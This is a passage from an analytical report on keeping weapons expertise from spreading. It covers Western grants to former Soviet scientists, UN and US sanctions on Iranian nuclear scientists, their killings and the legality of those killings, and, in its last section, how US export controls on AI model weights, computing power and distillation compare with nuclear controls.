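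The job figures were doubtful too. The Energy Department credited projects at one institute in the Moscow region with 350 jobs, but the institute could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time.

The Energy Department objected that the auditors had chosen the projects by judgement, and GAO accepted that its results could not be applied to the whole programme. Laboratory officials also said that participants on one project had orders not to discuss their weapons work, so some may have hidden relevant experience, although the auditors found that the project's leader had been free to declare his own weapons experience. Secrecy does not explain why about 15 per cent of the participants were born in 1970 or later, which made them at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

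Officials at Livermore defended paying younger scientists by arguing that older colleagues could pass their expertise on to them. The history of weapons laboratories supports that claim, but the same argument would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute indefinitely. By then the State Department had worked out how to tell when an institute no longer needed help. The Energy Department had not, and was still funding projects at 17 institutes that the State Department no longer considered in need.

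Several of the institutes also worked on Iran's Bushehr power reactor. The Arms Control Association says opponents used this to claim, inaccurately, that the United States was paying for an Iranian weapon programme, a charge that went further than the audit.

### Asking scientists whether they would go

None of these counts measures whether a grant made anyone less willing to work for a state seeking weapons. To find out, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and failed, and 38 per cent had never applied. Ball believed it was the first study to systematically compare participants in the American programmes with non-participants.

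About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq. According to the State Department, the question concerned a stay of a year or more. In her lecture, Ball put the share at 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. The two groups were equal in size, so these figures imply an overall share of 18 or 19 per cent, below the 21 per cent she also gave. She may have been quoting adjusted estimates. The researchers' conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, concluded that Western assistance works.

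The survey cannot establish that, because the grants were not awarded at random. Reviewers selected projects partly on merit, and scientists with foreign contacts and good prospects were probably more likely to apply. These scientists might have had little interest in moving to North Korea even without a grant. Respondents took the survey only once, so it could not show whether their views changed after the grants were paid. Failed applicants would have been a better comparison group than people who had never applied, but there were only about 70 of them.

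Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go, which supports the researchers' conclusion. If grant winners were simply better scientists with better options at home, Russian grants should have reduced it too. But Western grants could have gone to people who already felt close to the West.

The survey answers also need careful interpretation. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran would not necessarily have taken one, and the job need not have involved weapons. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey, so grant holders had a reason to give reassuring answers. Ball's laboratory took part in the Energy Department's programme.

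The sample has a more serious gap for nuclear know-how, because Russia's atomic energy ministry barred the researchers from its institutes, including the nuclear weapons laboratories. Among the scientists they reached, those who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. Older scientists were less willing. That partly supports the Energy Department's interest in younger people, although few of them had weapons experience to sell.

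### The exodus that did not happen

Very few former Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for states seeking nuclear weapons. Carrigan writes that the feared mass exodus never happened, though many scientists moved to the West. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) found that few had sold secrets, even though tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen.

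The grants can be only part of the reason scientists stayed. American money for the science centres reached 114 senior scientists in 1994 and fewer than 1,800 in 1996, after funding had already collapsed. Most of the people who might have left in the worst years therefore stayed, or found other work, without a grant. Some may have felt loyal to their country or not wanted to live in Pyongyang. The later grants might still have prevented departures as the hardship continued.

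Low emigration is also only partly reassuring. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned in a review of the ISTC that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, and that scientists could pass on information while travelling or over the internet. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already raised Carrigan's concern about foreigners training at former Soviet institutes. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. American reviewers could refuse grants to an institute that offered such training, but this would not have deterred an institute that earned more from its foreign students.

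### Vyacheslav Danilenko

The best-known allegation concerns a foreign expert who went to Iran to lecture. In November 2011 the IAEA reported "strong indications" that he had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, and the equipment to monitor its tests. *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, by Albright, Brannan and colleagues, quotes the finding and explains that such systems can be used in a nuclear weapon. Iran denied doing this work.

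The IAEA did not name the expert, but the Washington Post identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko. According to the Iran Times' *IAEA says Iran tinkers with bomb*, the expert told the agency that he had lectured in Iran on "explosion physics" from about 1996 to 2002. Danilenko denied helping with a bomb and said he only taught students how to make tiny synthetic diamonds for grinding and polishing, according to *Russian Scientist Denies Helping Iran's Nuclear Program* (Maher, 2011).

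The journalist Gareth Porter defended Danilenko in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons* (2011), writing that Danilenko had spent his whole career studying only diamonds made with explosives. Gorwitz replied in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns* that Danilenko had spent almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, working on explosions and measuring systems that mattered to weapon design. According to Dawn, the Russian newspaper that printed Danilenko's denial also reported that he had worked at the laboratory for decades, so Porter's headline is hard to defend unless it refers only to Danilenko's own research.

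The two accounts of what he taught are easier to reconcile. Controlling and measuring an explosion is useful both for making diamonds and for developing a weapon, so Danilenko could have taught an honest course on making diamonds that also helped his hosts develop a weapon. The public evidence supports the claim that he taught a relevant subject in Iran for about six years, but it does not show that he knew of a weapon project or took part in one. The claim that he was also involved in building a chamber for explosive tests rested on information from IAEA member states that outsiders could not check. Danilenko denied it, and a former IAEA inspector rejected the agency's account of the chamber.

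Whichever account is right, his case shows a weakness in paying scientists to do civilian work. Making industrial diamonds is the kind of peaceful business the programmes hoped to encourage, but it would also have maintained his knowledge of explosives.

### Russia leaves

In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC and gave no reason. Russian spokesmen had been saying since about 2006 that the work of moving weapons scientists into civilian jobs was finished, according to Schweitzer (2012). Russia's economy had recovered, and a senior official at its atomic energy agency told the American auditors in 2007 that its scientists no longer posed a risk. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes also said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of staff leaving for countries of concern.

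Suspicion probably also played a part. Several American programmes asked separately to visit the same secret sites, which convinced some Russians that the real purpose was spying. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the centre moved to Astana in Kazakhstan, where it still operates without Russia. With Russia's withdrawal, the United States lost a regular source of contact with Russian weapons institutes. By then, that contact may have mattered more to it than the grants' effect on scientists' incomes.

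### Iran's specialists

In 2026 the same worry arose about Iran, where American and Israeli strikes had damaged nuclear sites and killed a number of scientists but left many others alive. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, quoted by Fox News in April, warned that Iranian specialists might sell their expertise to other governments or armed groups, though she cited no case of anyone doing so. She rated the current risk of nuclear material reaching the black market as low, but said stolen material would become a greater danger if the government collapsed.

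The post-Soviet programmes would be hard to repeat in Iran, although Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, suggests them as a possible model. Russia's government signed the founding agreement, approved each proposal and certified its own weapons scientists. Iran's present government is unlikely to do the same for a programme with American money, and if it fell, there might be no authority able to. Iranian scientists would also have good reason to stay off any list of weapons experts, since being known for such work has got their colleagues killed.

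American experience outside the former Soviet Union has also been discouraging. The Energy Department extended its programme to Iraq and Libya in 2004, but by May 2007 its laboratories had spent 97 per cent of the money for Libya on managing and overseeing the projects. Many Soviet scientists could also move to the West. Most Iranians now cannot enter the United States, so an Iranian nuclear engineer who lost his salary would have fewer legal alternatives to an offer from a government that wanted nuclear weapons.

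## Sanctioning and killing nuclear scientists

Western governments offered Russian weapons scientists civilian work. They have mostly tried to deter Iranian scientists from nuclear work with penalties, and Israel has killed some of them. The UN Security Council put the nuclear physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani on a sanctions list in 2007, a bomb wounded him in 2010, and an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

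### What a sanctions listing does

The December 2006 resolution that told states to be careful about teaching Iranians also ordered them to freeze the assets of people involved in Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The Security Council named the first people itself and set up a committee of all its members to add others. In April 2012 the committee added two people and one organisation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1737 Committee Adds New Entries to Consolidated List* (2012).

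No court hears the evidence before the Council lists someone, and the resolution set no standard of proof. The entry for Abbasi-Davani called him a "senior scientist" at the defence ministry with links to the Institute of Applied Physics. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, describes the Institute of Applied Physics as a cover for weapon work. That same month, the Council asked for more in terrorism cases, telling states that proposed names for its Al-Qaida and Taliban list to give as much detail as possible about their reasons, according to a United Nations announcement.

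The US Treasury can list people if it has reason to believe they have materially helped to spread weapons of mass destruction. It may rely on classified evidence, and American courts seldom overturn its decisions. The United States listed Abbasi-Davani in 2012, when he was running Iran's atomic energy organisation, and the Treasury cited his contribution to enrichment. In 2019 the Treasury listed Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist and university president, for his part in the Amad Plan, Iran's organised weapon effort until 2003.

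A UN listing requires every state to freeze the person's assets on its territory and stop anyone there from giving him money. At first, states only had to notify the committee when a listed person entered or crossed their territory. The Council later banned some listed people from travelling. The United Nations' *Security Council 1737 Committee Approves Consolidation of Lists* (2008) records that the committee combined the separate lists. An American listing also bars US citizens and companies from dealing with the person, and foreign banks that do so risk losing access to the American financial system. In March 2020 the US Commerce Department put Tehranchi on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send him controlled American goods or technology.

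A scientist who draws an Iranian state salary and keeps no money abroad loses little from an asset freeze. A travel ban matters more because it keeps him out of the foreign laboratories where much know-how is passed on. Restrictions on purchases are easier to evade. In 2016 the Institute of Applied Physics agreed with a branch of Islamic Azad University to equip radiation laboratories and recruit graduate students. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that the Institute of Applied Physics shared an address and telephone number with SPND, the defence research organisation that took over much of the Amad Plan's work. A foreign supplier of laboratory equipment might have seen only an order from a university.

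Foreign colleagues can also face penalties for working with a listed scientist, but joint research with Iran has grown. The Hoover Institution found that papers with both American and Iranian authors rose from 2,051 in 2015 to 5,153 in 2024. Some had Iranian co-authors on US sanctions lists, and US government agencies helped fund some of the research. Most of this work probably had nothing to do with weapons. But the figures suggest that many universities either do not check co-authors against the lists or do not think that co-authoring a paper with a listed scientist breaks the rules.

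### Getting off the list

A person on a UN sanctions list can apply for removal through an office in the UN Secretariat. Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Measures to Ensure ‘Fair and Clear’ Procedures*, one committee member can put the request on the agenda by recommending removal. The committee then decides by consensus, so any member can block it. In the United States, a listed person can petition the Treasury on the grounds that it made a mistake or that his circumstances have changed, and can sue if it refuses. An Iranian scientist who had left weapon work would have trouble proving it without revealing secrets, for which his own government could punish him.

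Diplomacy removed far more names when the Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But if one of the countries in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025 (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'*, 2025). Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Triggers "Snapback" to Reinstate Sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports that on 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions off, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions because it did not require a vote.

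The UN's earlier sanctions on Iran, including travel bans and asset freezes, came back into force on 28 September (Sinaiee, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated*). The restored list has 43 people and 78 organisations, all listed before the 2015 deal, the Lokmat Times reported. Britain also reapplied 121 designations (UK government, *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran*).

The UN list is ten years old, so it is a poor guide to which scientists matter now. As the UN describes it, the list would include Abbasi-Davani, who had been dead for three months. Enforcement also depends on governments, and some, such as Russia's, reject the list, so a listed scientist can probably still visit Moscow. The American lists do not depend on the Security Council and stayed in force.

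Publishing the names may also put people in danger. In September 2011 Abbasi-Davani told an IAEA conference that three murdered colleagues had been listed, with their addresses, in documents connected with UN and European sanctions. He also suggested that the IAEA had helped the killers, but Tobey (2020), a former American non-proliferation official who reports the speech, says he had no evidence for this. A government able to track a man's car through Tehran would probably not need a sanctions list to learn his name. But the complaint gave Iran an argument for telling inspectors less about its staff.

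### Heisenberg and other early targets

In autumn 1942 the physicist Victor Weisskopf, after talking to Hans Bethe, suggested to Oppenheimer that the Allies kidnap Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. They feared that Heisenberg was building a bomb for Hitler. Tobey, drawing on a history by Thomas Powers, writes that officials ignored the idea for more than a year. Then the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped to the West with a sketch Heisenberg had given him. Bohr thought it showed a weapon, but it most likely showed a reactor. By February 1944 American intelligence officers were planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine.

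They dropped that plan, but in December 1944 they sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg did not shoot him.

Bethe later said that the idea made no sense by 1944, because the Allies knew by then that little was going on in Germany. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied under Heisenberg and still overestimated his role. A government choosing targets among Iranian engineers may have better surveillance, but it is unlikely to know their work as well as these scientists knew Heisenberg's.

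Most of the best-known attacks of the following decades involved Egypt or Iraq. In 1962, Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, reportedly killed Heinz Krug, a German who bought equipment for Egypt's missile programme. In June 1980 someone beat Yahya el-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel, and the police never identified the killer. The Mossad also allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer that year as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq. These attacks did not end Iraq's programme, since its main effort to enrich uranium came after them.

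### A count of nearly 100 cases

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* defines these as cases in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

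The definition counts threats together with murders. It also includes the Allied and Soviet capture of German scientists at the end of the Second World War, when both sides wanted to use the scientists as well as deny them to others. The count leaves out threats that stayed secret, and many attributions are only allegations. A list of attacks cannot show how the same programmes would have fared without them. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make the country want nuclear weapons more.

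### The deaths in Iran

Iran has lost more nuclear scientists to attacks since 2007 than any other country. Until 2025 the attacks were covert. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, blamed Israel and the United States for the bombings of November 2010 (*Iranian nuclear scientists attacked in Tehran*, Physics Today, 2010). Tobey notes that both countries denied Iran's accusations about the early killings. After another scientist was killed in January 2012, Wellerstein (2012) wrote that the attacks were, as far as he knew, a fairly new kind of non-proliferation policy.

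In June 2025 Israel openly claimed responsibility for killing scientists. It began bombing Iran on 13 June, and its military said the first wave had killed nine. On 23 June Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). The next day, Iranian state television announced the death of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, whose 17-year-old son had died in an earlier attack on him.

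The Institute for Science and International Security later put the total at 19. It started with eleven names published by the Israeli military and added eight from Iranian media. It found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an artificial intelligence expert who may have died from an explosion in the next building. The 19 dead therefore probably include people Israel had not chosen as targets.

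No comparable total exists for the war that Israel and the United States began in late February 2026. *Before winding down the war*, an April CNN report by Salem and Shalev, names three dead scientists and mentions many more.

| Date | Event | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour dies, reportedly of gas poisoning | Disputed; possibly an accident |
| January 2010 | A bomb kills Masoud Alimohammadi | Iran blames foreign states, which deny it |
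| November 2010 | Bombs kill Majid Shahriari and wound Abbasi-Davani | Iran blames Israel and the United States, which deny it |
| July 2011 | Gunmen kill Darioush Rezaeinejad | Iran blames Israel and the United States, which deny it |
| January 2012 | A bomb kills Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Iran blames Israel and the United States |
| November 2020 | A remote-controlled machine gun kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Iran blames Israel, which has not claimed it |
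| June 2025 | Air strikes kill at least 14 scientists | Israel claims it |
| Late February 2026 | Israeli and American strikes kill SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian | Reported by CNN |
| By early April 2026 | Mohammad Reza Kia and SPND's research head, Ali Fouladvand, die in separate attacks | Reported; Kia's mother described his death as an attack |

The table names six people who died before June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security also counts six, but researchers at Georgia Tech count ten. The counts probably differ because it is uncertain how some people died or whether they were connected with the nuclear programme.

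### How much expertise the killings removed

Zarka said that losing the whole group had set Iran's programme back "by quite a number of years", but he gave no calculation. The Institute for Science and International Security makes a fuller case, noting that nine of the eleven people on the Israeli list had worked on the Amad Plan and six had been senior managers at SPND. They had specialised in subjects such as explosives, computer simulation and testing. The institute argues that in such a secret programme, probably only a few people knew how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the old programme's archive, which could leave the successors with fewer documents, as well as fewer people, to learn from.

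This is plausible, given how much weapons laboratories elsewhere have relied on tacit knowledge. But the dead scientists were 60 years old on average and had long been preparing for their own replacement. In August and September 2003, Iran's leaders ordered that the Amad Plan be scaled down and hidden. According to memoranda that Israel took from the archive in 2018, Tehranchi told colleagues that staff numbers would not fall and that they should document everything they had done. Alimohammadi wanted to keep good people by giving them scientific work.

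Ten of the eleven also had university posts, and Tehranchi alone supervised dozens of theses. Responsible Statecraft (2020) describes two well-funded universities with military links, one of which admits many students each year on Revolutionary Guards scholarships. Graduates of such universities would know the physics but would not have taken part in Amad's tests, which ended more than twenty years ago.

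Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat quoted by Arab News, said that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would finish the job eventually. The president of the university that lost five of the scientists admitted that filling the gap would take time. Lamson, a former CIA analyst cited by Fox News, expected Iran to find replacements but thought the lost experience would be hard to make up. Most of these people agree that the killings did some damage and that the damage is temporary. They disagree about how long it will last, and none of them has published a method for estimating it.

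### Whether fear keeps scientists away

The killings could also slow a programme by frightening surviving scientists. *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (Dacey, 2010) reported that the attacks of 2010 left Iranian academics in a state of "critical fear". In 2025 Israel used social media to warn a much larger group that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. A scientist invited to join a secret project would now have to worry that his colleagues might inform on him, as well as about being bombed.

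Abbasi-Davani, by contrast, took charge of Iran's atomic energy organisation the year after the bomb wounded him. He later said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. His commitment proves little about younger scientists, who have less invested in the programme and could more easily choose another field. Nobody outside Iran knows how many have refused to join.

Fear of assassination has also made the programme harder to monitor. For years the IAEA sought to interview Fakhrizadeh, who was widely regarded as the architect of Iran's weapon programme. Iran refused, arguing that a meeting could expose him to assassination, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist* (2020). Tobey warned that inspectors cannot form a complete picture of a programme without talking to its staff, and that killings give everyone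 involved a strong reason to keep secrets. After the strikes of 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran. It became harder for outsiders to judge how much the killings had delayed the programme, if at all.

### Enrichment after Fakhrizadeh

Critics often cite the months after Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020 as proof that killing scientists does not work. Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce IAEA monitoring unless Iran received sanctions relief. Agahi argues that decisions expanding the programme followed the killing. By the next year Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

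This shows that Iran had the skill to enrich uranium without him, which nobody seriously doubted. Fakhrizadeh specialised in the weapon itself, and enriching more uranium does not show whether his successors could design one. The law also had other causes. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, and a version of the bill was already before parliament when he died. But his death probably made it harder for the government, which opposed the bill, to stop it. If so, the attack deprived the programme of one experienced manager but helped it acquire a much larger stock of enriched uranium, which was a poor result for the attackers.

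*Generate Plots*, a working draft, proposes a cleaner test using the attacks of November 2010, when bombers struck two physicists from the same university on the same morning and killed only one. It would compare the number of papers the university published in each man's fields before and after the attacks, to separate the effect of losing an expert from the effect of fear. But the two men shared 25 research topics, and the survivor soon left for a government job, so his fields partly lost an expert too. Academic papers are also a weak measure of secret weapons work.

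### Damaged sites and missing people

The deaths of 2025 are even harder to assess because they came during a bombing campaign. Israel and the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the conversion plant at Isfahan within days of the first killings. Work at the main sites stopped, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, a satellite-image assessment by the Washington research institute CSIS. Nobody can say how quickly the program would have advanced if only the scientists had been killed or only the plants had been damaged. Any delay since then results from the killings, the damage and the Iranian government's own decisions.

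The killings mainly removed people who knew about weapons, while the bombing mainly damaged plants that make material for them. Only two of the eleven people on the Israeli list had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical. CSIS argues that killing experts can be as damaging as destroying facilities, because running centrifuges and converting uranium take years of practice. This is true of those skills, but the argument does not fit the people who died.

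Obtaining fissile material was the slowest step in most earlier programmes, but Iran may be different. Avner Vilan, a former Israeli security official, said in July 2026 that Iran still had about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). If Iran can reach that uranium and enrich it further, designing and building the weapon could become the slowest step, and the loss of experts would matter more than before. If the uranium stays buried, that loss may make no difference for years.

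Recent forecasts don't support a long delay. Vilan said that Iran still had some centrifuges and the expertise to continue. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist in Paris quoted by Salem and Shalev, thought that a rapid effort could produce a simple weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. Her estimate already accounts for most of the killings. But nobody gave a comparable estimate for what Iran could do if the scientists were still alive, so we can't tell from it how much delay the killings caused.

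Iran's leaders may also want a bomb more than before. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, told the same conference as Vilan that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons necessary. Like the delay, this change followed the war as a whole, so the killings can explain only part of it.

### Soldiers, civilians and scientists

Whether a state may lawfully kill a foreign scientist depends first on whether the two countries are at war. In peacetime, a killing on another state's territory violates its sovereignty and the victim's right to life. The attacker could try to justify it as self-defence, but that normally requires an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The killings of 2010 to 2020 would have trouble meeting this test. Tobey points out that nuclear scientists pose no immediate threat of violence and are presumably obeying their own country's laws. American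 intelligence agencies still believed in 2025 that Iran was not actively pursuing a bomb. Israeli leaders replied that Iran could assemble one quickly, in which case waiting until an attack was imminent might leave too little time to stop it.

In an armed conflict, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, but it may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross consulted experts on this rule for guidance it published in 2009, and most thought civilian weapons scientists remained protected. Some worried that this was too strict for a person whose knowledge could decide a war, and gave the nuclear scientists of the Second World War as an example.

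Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the Iranian scientists were legitimate targets because they were helping to develop weapons for a government that called for Israel's elimination. He added that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. He is probably right, but their willingness to do so is not evidence that the law permits it. Laurie Blank, a specialist in the law of war at Emory University, said that outsiders did not know enough about the scientists' roles to judge.

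Her caution is sensible because the men differed so much. Abbasi-Davani had joined the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution and worked on the Amad Plan, but later sat in parliament. Tehranchi ran a civilian university that also seems to have helped SPND. Salem and Shalev could find little about Kia, who died in 2026, beyond a few research papers and a period as a doctoral student. A lawyer would need to know what each man was doing when he died, and Israel has not published that evidence for all of them.

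The strikes also killed many of the scientists' relatives. Even when the target is lawful, an attacker must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. The argument about delay therefore matters to the legal case, because the relatives' deaths are harder to justify if a scientist's deputy can take over within months.

Defenders of the killings argue that a few deaths are better than a nuclear attack. Tobey accepts that a government that fears destruction will probably put survival ahead of law and ethics, but he says this is a prediction, not a justification. Before 2025, a covert killing could also look like a less violent alternative to bombing, but that argument no longer applies when a state does both at once.

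Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and the historian Abbas Milani reject attacks on nuclear scientists as "morally indefensible". In an article summarised by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute (*Hecker & Milani*), they argue that the world needs these scientists' cooperation to reduce nuclear risks. They also point out that Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned its scientists. A scientist who may go to prison for refusing to work on a weapon cannot easily escape a threat by resigning, so threatening him is less fair and less effective.

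Others worry about the precedent. Physics World argued that research in nuclear science is no more inherently criminal than research in genetics or quantum technology, and that attacking people for their expertise erodes the distinction between civilians and soldiers. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst in Geneva, asked in 2025 whether Israel would start killing students who study physics. Zarka answered that Israel had killed these scientists for making weapons, not for knowing physics. But in 2026 an Israeli security source told CNN that the targets included "the ranks that could replace them". Zarka's defence does not cover people who might be useful to a weapon programme but have not yet worked on one.

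## What the nuclear record suggests for AI model weights and know-how

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, but it has reversed its position on restricting AI models. The most valuable part of a model is its weights, the numerical values learned in training, which can be copied as a file. Officials who wanted to require export licenses for weights worried, as nuclear suppliers do about designs, that nobody can recall a copy once it gets out. AI companies also have written methods and experienced researchers, and the nuclear comparison applies differently to weights, methods and researchers.

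### Weights, methods and experience

A thief can copy model weights, like centrifuge drawings, without the owner noticing. But someone who steals a drawing still needs a factory to make the centrifuges, as Khan did, while someone who steals weights needs only suitable computers to run them. Stealing weights is therefore more like stealing a finished plant that the thief can duplicate for the price of the hardware.

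A government could easily afford the chips needed to run a large model for a small number of users. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An intelligence agency with a few hundred users would not need many more chips than that, unlike a company serving millions of customers.

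Stolen weights also lose their value faster than centrifuge drawings. Iran got its first cascade of any size running nineteen years after it bought drawings, while Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. A thief can adapt stolen weights to new tasks, but the weights do not include instructions for training the next model.

The written methods, which include training code, choices of data and records of failed experiments, correspond to technical data in the nuclear guidelines. Some are already public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that weights are valuable partly because others can often find or work out a model's basic structure and code more easily than they can train new weights. A laboratory's unpublished tricks are harder to discover, but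 an employee could explain some of them in a sentence. A rival with enough computers can test such a tip quickly, whereas a new nuclear weapon programme may have no plutonium to experiment with.

AI researchers' experience is the closest match to weapon designers' tacit knowledge. However, American weapon designers worked for a few government laboratories and took up to ten years to train fully. AI researchers work for competing companies and can practise on small models that give results quickly, so a new team can probably learn faster. It will still have trouble gaining experience of the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

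### The American rule on weights

BIS published its framework on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send a model's weights to any country if the developer had not made them public and training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exceptions would have eased transfers to companies in low-risk places such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

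BIS thought storing weights even in an allied country with strong export controls created some risk of theft, so it wanted developers to keep them abroad only under strict security conditions, much as nuclear suppliers expect a buyer's security to match their own. BIS also hoped that slowing the spread of weights would give developers time to understand each generation of models and build protections before it reached the rest of the world.

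Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Steptoe reported that officials also thought the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations, and that BIS would not enforce it while preparing a replacement.

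The entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December 2026, BIS therefore has no licence requirement specific to model weights. Its general rules could still require a licence if the recipient is on a blacklist or wants the model for a weapons programme.

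The November rule instead controls access to computing power. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers and data centre operators now need a licence if they know the hardware will give companies based in China and other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips.

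BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS more authority over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule.

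| Activity | January 2025 rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending advanced closed weights abroad | Licence needed, with exceptions for low-risk recipients | No specific requirement |
| Publishing weights for anyone to download | No licence | No licence |
| Letting foreign customers use a model online | No new restriction | No general requirement, but some data centres that supply models to restricted companies may need a licence |
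| Renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Limits attached to some chip exports | Licence needed above the threshold |

The last entry in the third row is based on Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), which reads the rule as also covering remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies.

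Nuclear suppliers began with controls on goods and later added technology. American AI policy briefly added weights, then returned to relying on hardware. The current threshold makes sense for slowing the training of large models, but about 40 chips could hold a stolen copy of a model as large as Z.AI's, so the rule would do little to stop a thief from running it.

### Publication and foreign staff

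Under the 2025 rule, a company could have posted its model weights online without a licence but would have needed one to send the same file privately to a customer in India. Nuclear export controls also exempt public information, but American law makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone creates them, and no law does this for a private company's AI research.

BIS based the exemption for open weights on a July 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, which found too little evidence to justify restricting them. Licensing is also pointless once weights are public, because the developer cannot know who has downloaded them.

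The deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, depends on what is on the control list. Because model weights have no entry of their own, an American laboratory does not generally need a licence to give a Chinese citizen access to them. It might need one if the work also involved technology that BIS controls for another reason.

A future rule that covered weights and training methods without exempting staff would affect companies much more than a rule about shipments. Many leading researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, and the exemption for fundamental research would not cover methods that a company intends to keep secret. Officials would also have as much trouble finding employers who failed to apply for licenses as they already do with dual-use technology.

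### Copying a model through its answers

Most customers of American AI companies never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet, and the model runs on the company's computers. This resembles black-box supply, in which a buyer gets a working enrichment plant but not the knowledge to build another. The AI company has more control than a centrifuge supplier, because it keeps the machine and can cut off a customer at once.

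The comparison does not hold for what the customer receives. Enriched uranium reveals almost nothing about how to make a centrifuge rotor, but a developer can use one model's answers to train another, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

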